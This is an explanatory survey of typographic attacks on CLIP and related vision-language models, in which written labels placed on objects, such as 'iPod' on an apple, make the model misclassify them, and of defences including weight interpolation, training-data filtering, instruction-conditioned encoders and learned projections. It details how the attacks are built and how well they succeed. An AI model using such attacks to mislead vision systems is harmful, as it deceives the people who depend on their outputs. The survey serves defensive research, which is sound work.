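# Defences against typographic attacks on CLIP and similar vision-language models

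## How CLIP classifies images and how written words mislead it (2021)

A typographic attack is text placed in an image so that a model answers with the meaning of the text instead of the object shown. In an example from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), a dog carries a yellow tag with the word "mouse", and CLIP classifies the dog as a mouse. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI announced in January 2021, measures how well an image and a piece of text match. Developers have built it into systems for object detection, segmentation and image generation. Large vision-language models (LVLMs), which answer questions about images in text, often take their image encoder from CLIP or a close relative. Whatever misleads CLIP may therefore mislead these systems and models too, and Azuma and Matsui found the same weakness in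 an object detector derived from CLIP.

Researchers have proposed defences since 2022. Some retrain the model, some add a small trained part to it, some switch off the internal components that respond to text, and some edit the input image. All risk making the model worse on ordinary pictures, because the components that respond to a false label on an apple also respond to shop signs, book covers and packaging.

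### Matching pictures with texts

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from public sources on the internet. The model has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both encoders end in a linear layer that maps their output into the same space, so an image can be compared directly with a sentence. CLIP compares them using cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both embeddings to length one, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

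CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each batch, the computer calculates the similarity of every image to every text, which gives a square table of about a billion numbers with the true pairs along the diagonal. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) averages two errors, one for picking the text that came with each image from the 32,768 in its row, and one for picking the image that came with each text from its column. Training therefore raises the similarities on the diagonal and lowers the rest, which is why the method is called contrastive. Radford and colleagues first tried to make the model predict each caption word for word. They switched because matching whole texts was about four times as efficient as predicting even an unordered set of the caption's words.

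Zero-shot classification assigns an image to the class whose text description lies closest to it in the shared space, with no training on those classes. The user writes down a list of classes and puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns every sentence into an embedding once, and the user can store these for all later images. A new picture then needs only a single pass through the image encoder. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies each similarity by a number called the logit scale and applies the softmax function:

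$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s \cos(x, w_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s \cos(x, w_j))}$$

Here $x$ is the image embedding, $w_i$ is the text embedding of class $i$, and $s$ is the logit scale. Many papers instead divide by a temperature, which equals $1/s$. Radford and colleagues learned $s$ during training and capped it at 100.

An invented example shows how a small change in similarity can reverse the answer. Suppose there are two classes, the scale is at its cap, and a photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.22 with "a photo of an iPod". The scaled scores are 25 and 22. The probabilities depend only on the difference of 3, and *e* to the power of 3 is about 20, so the apple gets about 20/21, or 95%, and the iPod gets 5%. Now suppose someone sticks a note with the word "iPod" on the apple, and the two similarities swap. The iPod then gets 95%, as much as the apple did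 before, although each similarity has moved by only 0.03 on a range from −1 to 1.

The method works well on ordinary photographs. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, matching a well-known older network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images. Accuracy also depends on how the class descriptions are worded. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before the class name and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 such templates.

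### The parts of a vision transformer

Five versions of CLIP use a convolutional image encoder of the ResNet family, and three use a vision transformer. Most of the later defences apply to the transformer versions, which are named ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The letter B or L indicates a base or large network, and the final number is the side length of an image patch in pixels.

The transformer cuts the image into squares called patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 49 patches in ViT-B/32 and 256 in ViT-L/14. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. A final linear layer turns it into CLIP's image embedding, so a written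 word can affect the answer only if information about it reaches the class token.

Attention heads carry that information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens and copies a mixture of their contents, in those proportions, into that token. Every layer has several heads, each with its own learned weights, so one head may come to copy mainly from patches that contain letters while another does something else. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately, follows the heads.

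Each head and MLP adds its output to a token rather than overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The final class token is therefore its starting value plus one contribution from every head and MLP. A researcher can compute each contribution, identify which ones depend on written text, and remove some of them. Removing a contribution from an early layer also changes the input to all later layers, so the effect is not a simple subtraction from the sum.

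### How the weakness came to light

The discovery grew out of a study of single neurons by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021). *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet image encoders, mostly in a mid-sized version, and found many neurons that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costume, comic drawings of the character and the written word "spider". According to the contributors' notes, Alec Radford first observed that CLIP was learning to read and proposed typographic attacks as a line of research.

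If the same neuron responds to an object and to its written name, then writing the name should have much the same effect as showing the object. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, gives the example of a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog makes the classifier label it a piggy bank.

Goh and colleagues first put false handwritten labels on several household objects, photographed them and found that the label often changed the classification. The apple with a note reading "iPod" comes from this series. To measure how often such attacks succeed, they then wrote software that printed a word eight times, in the same places and style, on each of 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. They counted an attack as a success if the model ranked the target class first, and excluded images that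 it had already put in that class.

Without any attack, the model classified 74.2% of images correctly. When the word "trash" was added, it classified 95.4% of images as waste containers. "Shark" led it to classify 62.2% as great white sharks, "meow" 46.5% as Siamese cats, and dollar signs 36.4% as piggy banks. The strongest attacks had a 97% success rate while changing only about 7% of the pixels. "Trash" and "meow" are not the names of the classes the model chose, so it does more than match the spelling of a word to the spelling of a class name.

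The 97% success rate is what a good attack can achieve, not what an average word does. Goh and colleagues chose words for their strength, partly by looking for neurons sensitive to particular strings and partly by trying all the short ImageNet class names, and they repeated each word eight times. The tabulated success rates also come from a linear probe, a classifier fitted to CLIP's image features with labelled examples, rather than from zero-shot classification. They show that text changes the image features substantially, but they don't measure the zero-shot failure rate. The contributors' notes do record that Chelsea Voss confirmed the attacks in the zero-shot setting as well.

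A smaller experiment did use zero-shot classification. It was based on the Stroop test from psychology, in which people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The mismatch makes people slower and more prone to mistakes. CLIP cannot slow down for hard cases, and Goh and colleagues found that it had a very high error rate on the same stimuli. They also found that CLIP could identify text as Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, but they found no word in a non-Latin script that it connected with a meaning.

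Most earlier attacks on image classifiers required computation. An attacker would use the model's gradients to find a barely visible change to the pixels or to design a sticker with an optimised pattern. A typographic attack needs neither computation nor access to the model, but it works only against models that have learned to connect written words with things.

The softmax compares only the descriptions on the user's list, which normally doesn't include "an apple with a note that says iPod". If it did, that description might well score highest. A web caption for such a picture would quite likely mention the iPod, and CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, so the image's high similarity to "iPod" is not obviously an error. It becomes one when the user wants the name of the object and has no way to say so. The choice of defence depends on whether the embedding still represents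 the apple as well as the word. If it does, a defence can try to recover the apple from the embedding. If it doesn't, the defence has to act earlier, inside the encoder or on the image.

### Why training on web images teaches a model to read

CLIP learned to read although nobody set out to teach it. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) hypothesise that this ability comes from the training data, where text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names. The contrastive loss makes this plausible, because an encoder lowers its loss by matching an image to the right caption among 32,768 candidates. Dozens of those captions may be about books or bottles, and the title on the cover or the brand on the label is the surest way to find the right one. The same reasoning suggests filtering images with text out of the training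 data as a remedy.

Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image encoder, without the text encoder, could match a photograph to a picture of the right word printed on a white background. It did so for 10.58% of photographs in ImageNet and 15.58% in Places 365, a collection of scenes. Chance would give well under 1% on either dataset. Ordinary zero-shot classification scored much higher, at 63.36% and 39.47%, but the results still show that the image encoder places printed words near photographs of the things they name in the embedding space.

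Materzyńska and colleagues then tested spelling by itself. The model had to match a picture of a string of letters to the same string among 20,000 in the text encoder's space. It succeeded for 76.38% of real English words and 61.77% of random strings that were almost certainly not in its training data. CLIP has evidently learned something about letters that does not depend on knowing the word. This gave the researchers reason to hope that they could separate reading text from recognising objects.

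Reading the text in an image also helps CLIP when the text is true. In the blog post *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. False names misled CLIP, but correct names raised its accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. Although this is an artificial case, much of the text in real photographs is true, and a model that no longer responds to text loses that benefit.

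### How researchers measure the damage

Clean accuracy is zero-shot accuracy on images without added attack text. Attacked accuracy is the share of attacked images for which the model still names the depicted object, and the text confusion rate is the share for which it names the class written in the image. Suppose a model names the object in 50 of 100 attacked photographs, the written class in 40 and something else in 10. A defence might reduce the written-class answers from 40 to 10 while the model still names the object in only 50. A low text confusion rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a defence helps the model recognise objects.

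The accuracy budget is the largest drop in clean accuracy that a defence may cause, often one percentage point. A limit is needed because a model damaged badly enough to give the same answer to every picture would almost never name the written class, and so would appear to resist the attack. The choice of prompts can change accuracy by more than one point. For the same ViT-B/32 model on ImageNet, Materzyńska and colleagues report 63.36% with carefully chosen class descriptions and 56.72% without them, while Azuma and Matsui report 62.02% with one plain template. The defended and undefended models must therefore be run with the same prompts to show that a defence stays within its budget.

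Accuracy under attack depends on the test set, and three collections of photographs recur in the literature. The first, Disentangling, is named after the paper by Materzyńska and colleagues, who describe it as 180 images of 20 objects with 8 typographic attacks, although one of their figure captions gives the total as 200. Azuma and Matsui count 171 images in 19 categories. Both 180 and 171 would fit nine photographs per object, with one object missing from the later count, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. The PAINT collection contains 110 attack photographs, released in 2022 with the defence of the same name, which interpolates between two sets of model weights.

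Azuma and Matsui considered these two sets too small and made a third, RTA-100, with 1,000 images in 100 categories. They wrote the name of a wrong object on a coloured tag, attached the tag to the real object and photographed it with a phone from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. A frisbee, for example, has a tag with the word "pen" on it. They randomly varied the tag colour, the ink colour and the style of the lettering. Azuma and Matsui say that RTA-100 contains only photographs and that their synthetic images form separate datasets, although some later papers describe RTA-100 as a mixture of real and synthetic attacks.

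Azuma and Matsui made their images with overlaid text by following a recipe from the PAINT work. They took ten existing image datasets, chose a wrong class name for each picture and printed it once at a random position, in one of three fonts and eight colours, at a size between 20 and 40 points. Overlaid text is easy to produce in any quantity, and every attacked image has a clean original, so researchers can measure the fall in accuracy directly. Accuracy fell from 62.02% to 39.10% on ImageNet. On the satellite pictures of EuroSAT it fell from 42.98% to 4.86%, which is worse than guessing among that dataset's ten classes. However, other laboratories choose other fonts, sizes and positions, so two papers that both report on "ImageNet with text" may have tested different things.

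| Test set | Images | Categories | Kind of attack | Attacked accuracy of unmodified CLIP (ViT-B/32), as measured by Azuma and Matsui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | 180 or 171 | 20 or 19 | Photographed objects with false labels | 43.27% |
| PAINT photographs | 110 | 89 | Photographed objects with false labels | 50.00% |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | Photographed objects with handwritten tags | 47.20% |
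| Overlaid text | Ten datasets | Varies | One printed word per image | 34.59% on average |

For the photographs, Azuma and Matsui let the model choose among all the object names and all the names on the tags. Other choices change the result. On Disentangling, Materzyńska and colleagues themselves measured 49.4% for unmodified CLIP, six points more than the figure in the table. The small size of the sets adds uncertainty. By the usual formula for a sample proportion, the 95% margin is about 3 points either way for RTA-100, more than 7 for Disentangling and more than 9 for the PAINT photographs. Comparisons between two defences tested on the same photographs are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, but a lead of two or three points on the PAINT photographs represents only two or three pictures. SCAM, a larger photographic benchmark, appeared only in 2025.

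## Retraining the image encoder with interpolated weights or filtered data (2022–2023)

The simplest defence is to fine-tune CLIP, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The dataset contains many attacked images, each labelled with the object it shows, and training continues until the model stops choosing the written word. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than the original training, but it tends to make the model worse at whatever the new dataset leaves out. Researchers have tried to avoid this by moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back to their original values, or by training a new model from scratch on images that contain less text.

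### What fine-tuning does to other tasks

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the error on the new images only, so it can make the model worse on other images, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, if the new images show scenes with false words printed on them and contain no dogs, fine-tuning can lower the training error while making the model worse at recognising dog breeds. Zero-shot classification is especially vulnerable because fine-tuning the image encoder can move the embedding of a dog photograph while the embedding of the text "a photo of a dog" stays the same.

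In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) measured how much accuracy CLIP loses on other tasks when it is fine-tuned on a new one. In one run, they fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 128. Its accuracy on SVHN rose from 31.5% to 97.2%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.4% to below 48%. The larger ViT-L/14 lost only about three points on ImageNet after the same fine-tuning.

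Fine-tuning often also removes CLIP's main attraction, which is that the user can write a new list of descriptions to classify images. A common recipe puts a new final layer on the network, with one output for each class in the training set, so the network can no longer answer with any other class.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Ilharco and colleagues call their method PAINT, short for "patching with interpolation". In the first of its two steps, they fine-tune the model on the task they want to improve, which they call the patching task. They don't add a new final layer, but use the text embeddings of the class descriptions, which stay frozen during training. Only the image encoder changes, and it must still fit the original text embeddings. The fine-tuned model accepts any list of descriptions, just as the original did.

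The second step is to average the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zs}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{zs}}$ stands for the weights of the original zero-shot model, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the weights after fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ for a number between 0 and 1. The formula applies to each weight separately. For example, if fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.10 to 0.30, the interpolated weight is 0.15 when $\alpha$ is 0.25. The result is a single model with the same size and speed as the original.

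To choose $\alpha$, Ilharco and colleagues went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and tested each mixture on held-out images from the patching task and from a second task that the model already did well, usually ImageNet. They kept the value with the highest average of the two accuracies. None of this requires more training. The house-number run with ViT-B/32 shows how the two accuracies move:

| α | Accuracy on house numbers (SVHN) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
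|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 31.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.10 | 50.1% | 63.4% |
| 0.25 | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| 0.30 | 84.3% | 62.6% |
| 0.50 | 95.2% | 60.5% |
| 0.75 | 97.0% | 55.0% |

PAINT works because most of the gain comes early in the interpolation, before most of the loss. Moving a tenth of the way from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones adds almost 19 points on house numbers, with no visible loss on ImageNet. Going from halfway to three-quarters of the way adds less than two points on house numbers and loses more than five on ImageNet.

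The selection rule does not limit how much ImageNet accuracy can fall. In this run, the average of the two accuracies is highest at an $\alpha$ of about 0.5, where ImageNet accuracy has dropped by three points. Keeping the drop to one point would mean stopping at 0.30, with 84.3% accuracy on the digits. The conflict almost disappears with ViT-L/14, since the model halfway between the two sets of weights scored 97.5% on house numbers and lost only a few tenths of a point on ImageNet. Across nine patching tasks, PAINT raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by 15 to 60 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point each time. Ilharco and colleagues found that PAINT worked less well on smaller transformers, and less well on ResNets than on transformers of similar size.

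Averaging the weights of two networks often works when one was fine-tuned from the other and its weights have not moved far. It can also fail, because a network contains many nonlinear steps, so the average of two good sets of weights could easily be a bad one. The advantage of large models is consistent with this, since Ilharco and colleagues found that the weights of larger models pointed in more similar directions before and after fine-tuning.

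Stopping fine-tuning early, using a lower learning rate, or penalising movement away from the original weights achieves much the same compromise. In the comparisons by Ilharco and colleagues, interpolation reproduced the trade-offs that these methods offered from a single fine-tuning run, whereas the other methods need a new run for each trade-off. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes most heavily in the weights that mattered most for the earlier training, did slightly better than interpolation on two of three datasets and worse on the third. It also needs access to the original training data, which OpenAI has not released.

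### From printed words on scenes to notes on objects

For typographic attacks, the patching task was SUN397, a collection of scene photographs in 397 classes such as "raceway". Ilharco and colleagues printed a randomly chosen wrong class name on each picture in both the training set (about 18,000 pictures) and the test set (about 20,000), with a thin outline in a second colour to keep the word visible against any background. They then fine-tuned CLIP transformers of different sizes on the training set and interpolated the weights as before. Azuma and Matsui later adopted this method of adding text to images.

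They then tested the models on the 110 PAINT photographs. Annotators were instructed to write the name of an object on a sticky note, put the note on a different object, and photograph it with the object centred and the writing legible. The collection includes calipers labelled "ruler", an artichoke labelled "pineapple" and a graphics processor labelled "CPU". For each photograph, the model chose between two descriptions, one for the object and one for the word on the note.

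Patching raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on these choices by 41 percentage points, or about 45 photographs, which is far more than chance could explain even in such a small set. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. Ilharco and colleagues show the results for the other models as curves, from which they conclude that larger models are more susceptible to typographic attacks and that patching also helps them more.

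None of the 397 scene classes appears in the photographs, either as an object or as a written word. Fine-tuning could have taught the model to discount only the 397 words it had seen used falsely, which would leave it vulnerable to a new word such as "pineapple". The photographs also have handwriting instead of computer fonts, and single objects instead of wide views. A gain of 41 points under these conditions suggests that the image encoder learned to give less weight to writing in general. Users can't know in advance which words an attacker will write, so a defence that didn't transfer to new words would have little practical value.

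Such transfer is common with PAINT, but not certain. When Ilharco and colleagues split a dataset of satellite pictures into two halves with different classes and patched ViT-L/14 on one half, the model's accuracy on the other half rose by 7.3 points. Patching on the whole dataset lowered accuracy on another collection of aerial views by 1.3 points. For the attack experiment, they do not report how the model performs on the photographs after fine-tuning on SUN397 without the false words, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from training on attacks.

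The test is easier than ordinary zero-shot classification because the model chooses between only two answers, the object and the written word, so guessing gives 50%. Since patching raised accuracy by 41 points, the unpatched ViT-L/14 scored at most 59%, which is at best slightly better than guessing. If a mug carries a note saying "desk", the patched model is counted as correct when it scores "mug" above "desk", even if "bowl" would have scored higher than both. With only two answers, attacked accuracy and text confusion rate also always add up to 100%, so a defence that only pushed the image away from the written word would score as well as one that recovered the object. The small loss on ImageNet makes it unlikely that PAINT did only that. Still, the 41-point gain isn't comparable with results from tests like Azuma and Matsui's, in which the model chooses among all the class names in the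 dataset.

The experiment has had a lasting influence. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), which switches off attention heads instead of retraining, describes state-of-the-art defences as relying on fine-tuning. The 110 photographs are also still used as a test set, for example in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026).

### How captions teach a model to read

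PAINT takes a model that can already read text in images and makes it rely less on that text. If CLIP learned to read from its training data, as Materzyńska and colleagues suggested, a new model trained on images without text should not learn to read.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, examined the captions and images of LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web. It is the best-known substitute for OpenAI's training data, which is private. Using a text-recognition program, they found writing in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of the words in the captions also appeared in the caption's image, or 30% allowing for small differences in spelling. They call a caption that repeats words from its image a parrot caption.

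LAION's filtering probably made this worse. Its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to score each image-caption pair and discarded those with a similarity below 0.28. Lin and colleagues painted over the text in a large sample of images and found that the average similarity with the caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead painted over areas with the shapes and positions of text from other images, it fell only to 0.326. Written words therefore help a pair pass the filter, and models trained on the filtered data see more images from which they can learn to recognise text. OpenCLIP, an open-source version trained on LAION-2B, does respond to text more strongly than OpenAI's model. It gave words printed on a blank background an average similarity of 0.368 with the same words as text, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model.

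Lin and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training small versions of CLIP on different selections of 12 million pairs. A ViT-B model scored 31.4% on ImageNet after training on a random selection, 37.0% when none of the images contained text, and 12.9% when all of them did. In another series, with 3 million pairs per model, every image contained text but the captions differed. When the captions repeated none of the text, the model scored 13.2%, about the same as the 13.1% from a random selection of that size. When at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the image, it scored only 2.9%. Text in an image seems to do little harm to what the model learns unless the caption repeats it, which lets the model match the two by reading alone.

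Lin and colleagues then built a larger training set by removing every image in which they had detected text. They also filtered for quality and removed duplicates, which left 107 million of the two billion pairs. In the model trained on this set, printed words had a similarity of only 0.163 with their text, about half the figure for OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model and 66.6% for OpenCLIP. Its average over 38 datasets was 44.3%, compared with 52.5% and 56.5% respectively.

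The filtered model is more than ten points less accurate, but OpenAI's model was trained on almost four times as many pairs and OpenCLIP's on nearly twenty times as many. In the small experiments, which used equal amounts of data, removing text *raised* accuracy. If strict filtering hurts accuracy, it is more likely because it leaves too little data. The similarity with printed words is also only an indirect sign of robustness, because it doesn't show how often the model would answer "iPod" instead of "apple".

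### Keeping the images in which text is not everything

Strict filtering discards many useful pictures. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In 20.7% of them, only the text in the image matched the caption, as with many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the picture matched it. They give the example of a wine bottle with "vintage" on the label and "vintage wine" as the caption, from which a model can still learn what a bottle looks like. A further 9.8% contained unrelated text, such as a website's name.

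T-MARS (text masking and re-scoring) tries to discard only images that match their captions solely through the text in them. A detector finds the areas with text, without reading them, and the program fills each with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. An existing CLIP model then compares the masked image with the caption. If the similarity is still high, the picture itself must match the caption. The program ranks all pairs by this score and drops the lower half. The new model trains on the remaining images with their text intact.

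In the sample of 500, the method removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text matched. It also removed 50 of the 96 pairs in which both text and picture matched, and 76 of the 234 that had no text, because their captions fitted poorly. Even so, on a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/32 rose from 20.4% without further filtering to 25.8%. An older filter, which removes images whose text overlaps with the caption, reached 23.1%. All the models saw the same number of images during training, so those with less data saw each image more often.

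Maini and colleagues compared T-MARS with ordinary filtering by CLIP similarity on a pool of 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for data filtering. T-MARS did better on ImageNet (33.0% against 27.3%) but worse on tasks that involve finding the right image or caption (29.4% against 32.8%).

Maini and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment more relevant to attacks. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures, added further pairs of one kind at a time, and measured the change in accuracy per million pairs added. Pairs in which only the text matched the caption were about as harmful as mislabelled ones (−0.89 and −0.80). Pairs with a matching picture all helped about equally, whether the picture had no text (+0.23), matching text (+0.27) or unrelated text (+0.24). They made the pairs with unrelated text by printing a random caption over a picture and keeping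 the true caption as the label. Ilharco and colleagues had altered SUN397 images in almost the same way to simulate attacks, so these pairs are in effect attacked images with correct labels. A filter that removes every image with text would discard natural examples of such pairs along with the book covers. The experiment measured only ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't show whether these pairs make a model more robust.

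### Testing a filtered model against attacks

Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested filtering against typographic attacks in *Less is More* (2023). They began with 1.1 billion image-text pairs from public and internal datasets. A detector found text in about 40% of the images, and removing these left 0.7 billion pairs. They trained a ViT-B/16 model on each set for the same 340,000 steps. They also trained a third model on a random 0.7 billion pairs from the full set as a control, and a fourth on all 1.1 billion images with the text blurred beyond recognition.

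They printed a wrong class name at a random position on each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each class, they used the name of the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confused with it. If the model had made no mistakes on a class, they used the one with the most similar description. Their example is a picture of a duck with the word "goose" on it. This is a harder test than a random word because the picture already gives some support to the wrong answer.

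The model trained on the full set scored 68.66% on the clean images and 35.73% on the attacked ones, a drop of 33 points. The model trained only on images without text scored 70.77% and 68.78%, a drop of 2 points. Training on the random selection of 0.7 billion pairs gave 68.18% on clean images, so the higher clean accuracy didn't come from using a smaller set. Blurring the text left clean accuracy at 68.34% and improved attacked accuracy much less than removing the images did. One possible reason is that the captions still contained the blurred words, so the model had to match them to images where they were no longer legible.

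On these figures, filtering is one of the few defences that does not reduce clean accuracy, but it cannot repair an existing model. Training a new one takes far more computing than PAINT. Cao and colleagues used 256 TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning) and trained each model on about 11 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats. For ViT-L/14, Ilharco and colleagues estimate that the original training took about 10,000 times as much computing as applying PAINT. Outsiders cannot repeat the Apple experiment exactly because most of the data is internal. The attack used printed words, and a detector that finds most printed words in the training images may miss more of the handwriting, so the model could still learn to read some of it.

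The other cost is that the model may no longer be able to read. Cao and colleagues accept this and argue that reading is a separate problem for a separate program. Lin and colleagues measured what it would mean for systems that must do both. They trained BLIP, a vision-language model that can answer questions and write captions, on different selections of 3 million pairs, and then fine-tuned it for each task:

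| Task | Random selection | Images without text | Images with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about ordinary photographs (VQAv2) | 71.1% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Questions that require reading (TextVQA) | 15.4% | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Finding an ordinary photograph from its caption (COCO) | 48.9% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Finding an image from a caption that mentions its text (TextCaps) | 56.3% | 31.8% | 70.1% |

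Training without text barely changed performance on tasks with ordinary photographs, but it lowered performance on the retrieval task that depends on reading by more than 24 points. ImageNet accuracy would not show such a loss, because recognising the objects in ImageNet rarely requires reading. Ilharco and colleagues report the drop in accuracy from PAINT's typographic patch only on ImageNet, so their results would not show a loss in reading either.

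### Telling the encoder what to look for

Filtering trains the model to ignore text in all cases, while a later method called LIVE lets the user decide when it should. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) retrained the image encoder of SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP from Google, to take an instruction along with the image. The frozen text encoder turns the instruction into an embedding, and a small added layer passes this to the vision transformer together with the image patches. The same photograph therefore gets different embeddings for questions about the fruit in it and questions about the writing.

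Mao and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write several questions and answers about each ImageNet training image, which gave about 16.4 million examples. They trained the encoder to embed each image-question pair near its answer and away from other answers. In their demonstration, an instruction to attend to the type of fruit lets the model ignore a misleading word in the image.

A user of LIVE can therefore specify whether the apple or the note on it matters, which CLIP does not allow, without the model losing its ability to read text. PAINT and filtering, by contrast, make a model less sensitive to text whatever the question is. On MMVP, a benchmark of paired images that look alike but differ in some detail, accuracy rose from 37.0% with the original SigLIP to 76.3% with LIVE. On questions about text, it rose from 26.7% to 66.7%, though that category is small.

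LIVE loses some of CLIP's convenience. An ordinary CLIP embedding works for any later list of classes, so a company can compute it once for each picture in its archive and store it. A LIVE embedding depends on the instruction, so each new instruction requires running the image encoder again on every picture. The protection also depends on the user giving the right instruction. An instruction that asks only what the image shows doesn't specify whether the model should take the writing into account.

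## Adding a trained projection or text prefix to a frozen model (2022–2023)

Two defences leave CLIP's weights as they are and train only a small addition, whereas PAINT and data filtering change the image encoder and therefore every image embedding. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau multiply CLIP's output embeddings by a learned matrix to remove the directions that represent written words. Azuma and Matsui insert one learned token before each class name in the text descriptions and leave the image embeddings unchanged. Both defences work only if the embedding of an attacked image still represents the object.

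### What survives in the embedding of an attacked image

Materzyńska and colleagues printed words on ImageNet pictures and, using only CLIP's image embeddings, correctly matched 89.97% of the altered pictures to their originals among some 20,000 candidates. The same kind of alteration lowered zero-shot accuracy from 56.72% to 33.04%. This suggests that the embedding kept most of the picture's content even when the classifier gave a wrong answer, although background and colours may be enough to find the original.

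The image encoder's output also retains the written word. Hufe and colleagues trained linear probes on the class token in the last layer of several OpenCLIP models. On images with wrong class names printed on them, the probes identified the printed name more than 99% of the time in every model. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of a vector's entries, so the information about the word must lie along fixed directions in the vector space. If the information about the object lies along other directions, a matrix can keep it and remove the information about the word.

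In an invented example, each embedding has three numbers, which stand for apples, iPods and the written word "iPod", in that order. An apple with the note has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). The text "a photo of an apple" has (1, 0, 0), and "a photo of an iPod" has (0, 0.6, 0.8) because CLIP has learned to match that text with pictures of both the device and the written word. The image's similarity is 0.60 to the apple text and 0.64 to the iPod text, so CLIP labels the image "iPod". Deleting the third number from all three embeddings changes the similarities to 1 and 0, so CLIP labels the image "apple".

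### Training the projection

CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, and no single dimension represents writing. Materzyńska and colleagues therefore trained a matrix $W$ to find the directions that represent it. For each ImageNet picture, they put together five items: the picture itself, its class description ("an image of" and the class name), a string of letters as text, an image of that string on a white background, and the picture with the string printed on it. Half the strings were English words from a training list of 182,329, and half were random letters.

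They trained two versions of the matrix with opposite aims. "Forget to spell" is the defence, and "learn to spell" keeps the writing and discards the rest. Each version pulls some pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart:

| Pair | Forget to spell | Learn to spell |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and its class description | Together | Apart |
| Picture with printed string and the class description | Together | Apart |
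| Picture with printed string and the same picture without it | Together | Apart |
| Image of the string and the string as text | Apart | Together |
| Picture with printed string and image of the string | Apart | Together |
| Picture with printed string and the string as text | Apart | Together |

Every pair has its own contrastive loss, of the same form as in CLIP's original training. If $L_{\text{object}}$ is the sum of the losses for the top three rows and $L_{\text{spelling}}$ the sum for the bottom three, the full loss for the defence is

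$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{object}} - L_{\text{spelling}} + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{T}\rVert$$

The "learn to spell" loss swaps the signs of the first two terms. The encoders stay frozen, so training adjusts only $W$ and can use precomputed embeddings.

The last term, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.5, penalises $W$ when $WW^{T}$ differs from the identity matrix $I$. If $W$ has one row for each dimension it keeps, the entries of $WW^{T}$ are the dot products of its rows, so $WW^{T}$ equals $I$ exactly when every row has length one and all rows are at right angles. Such a matrix can rotate an embedding and drop some of its directions, but it cannot stretch or squeeze the remaining directions relative to each other. With 512 rows, it drops nothing and only rotates the embedding, which leaves all cosine similarities unchanged. Consistent with this, Materzyńska and colleagues found that their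 512 by 512 matrix performed almost exactly like unmodified CLIP.

Without the penalty, the "forget to spell" matrix scored 12.89% on clean ImageNet pictures and 9.40% on pictures with added text, far below undefended CLIP on both. Materzyńska and colleagues conclude that an unconstrained matrix does not preserve what CLIP had learned.

For "learn to spell" they tried 32 to 512 dimensions in steps of 32, and 64 worked best for matching images of strings to text. For "forget to spell" 256 worked best, judged by how well attacked pictures matched their clean originals. They also found that the defence worked best for their purposes with only one of the three repelling losses, so the final version pulls three pairs together and pushes one apart.

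### What the projection gains and what it costs

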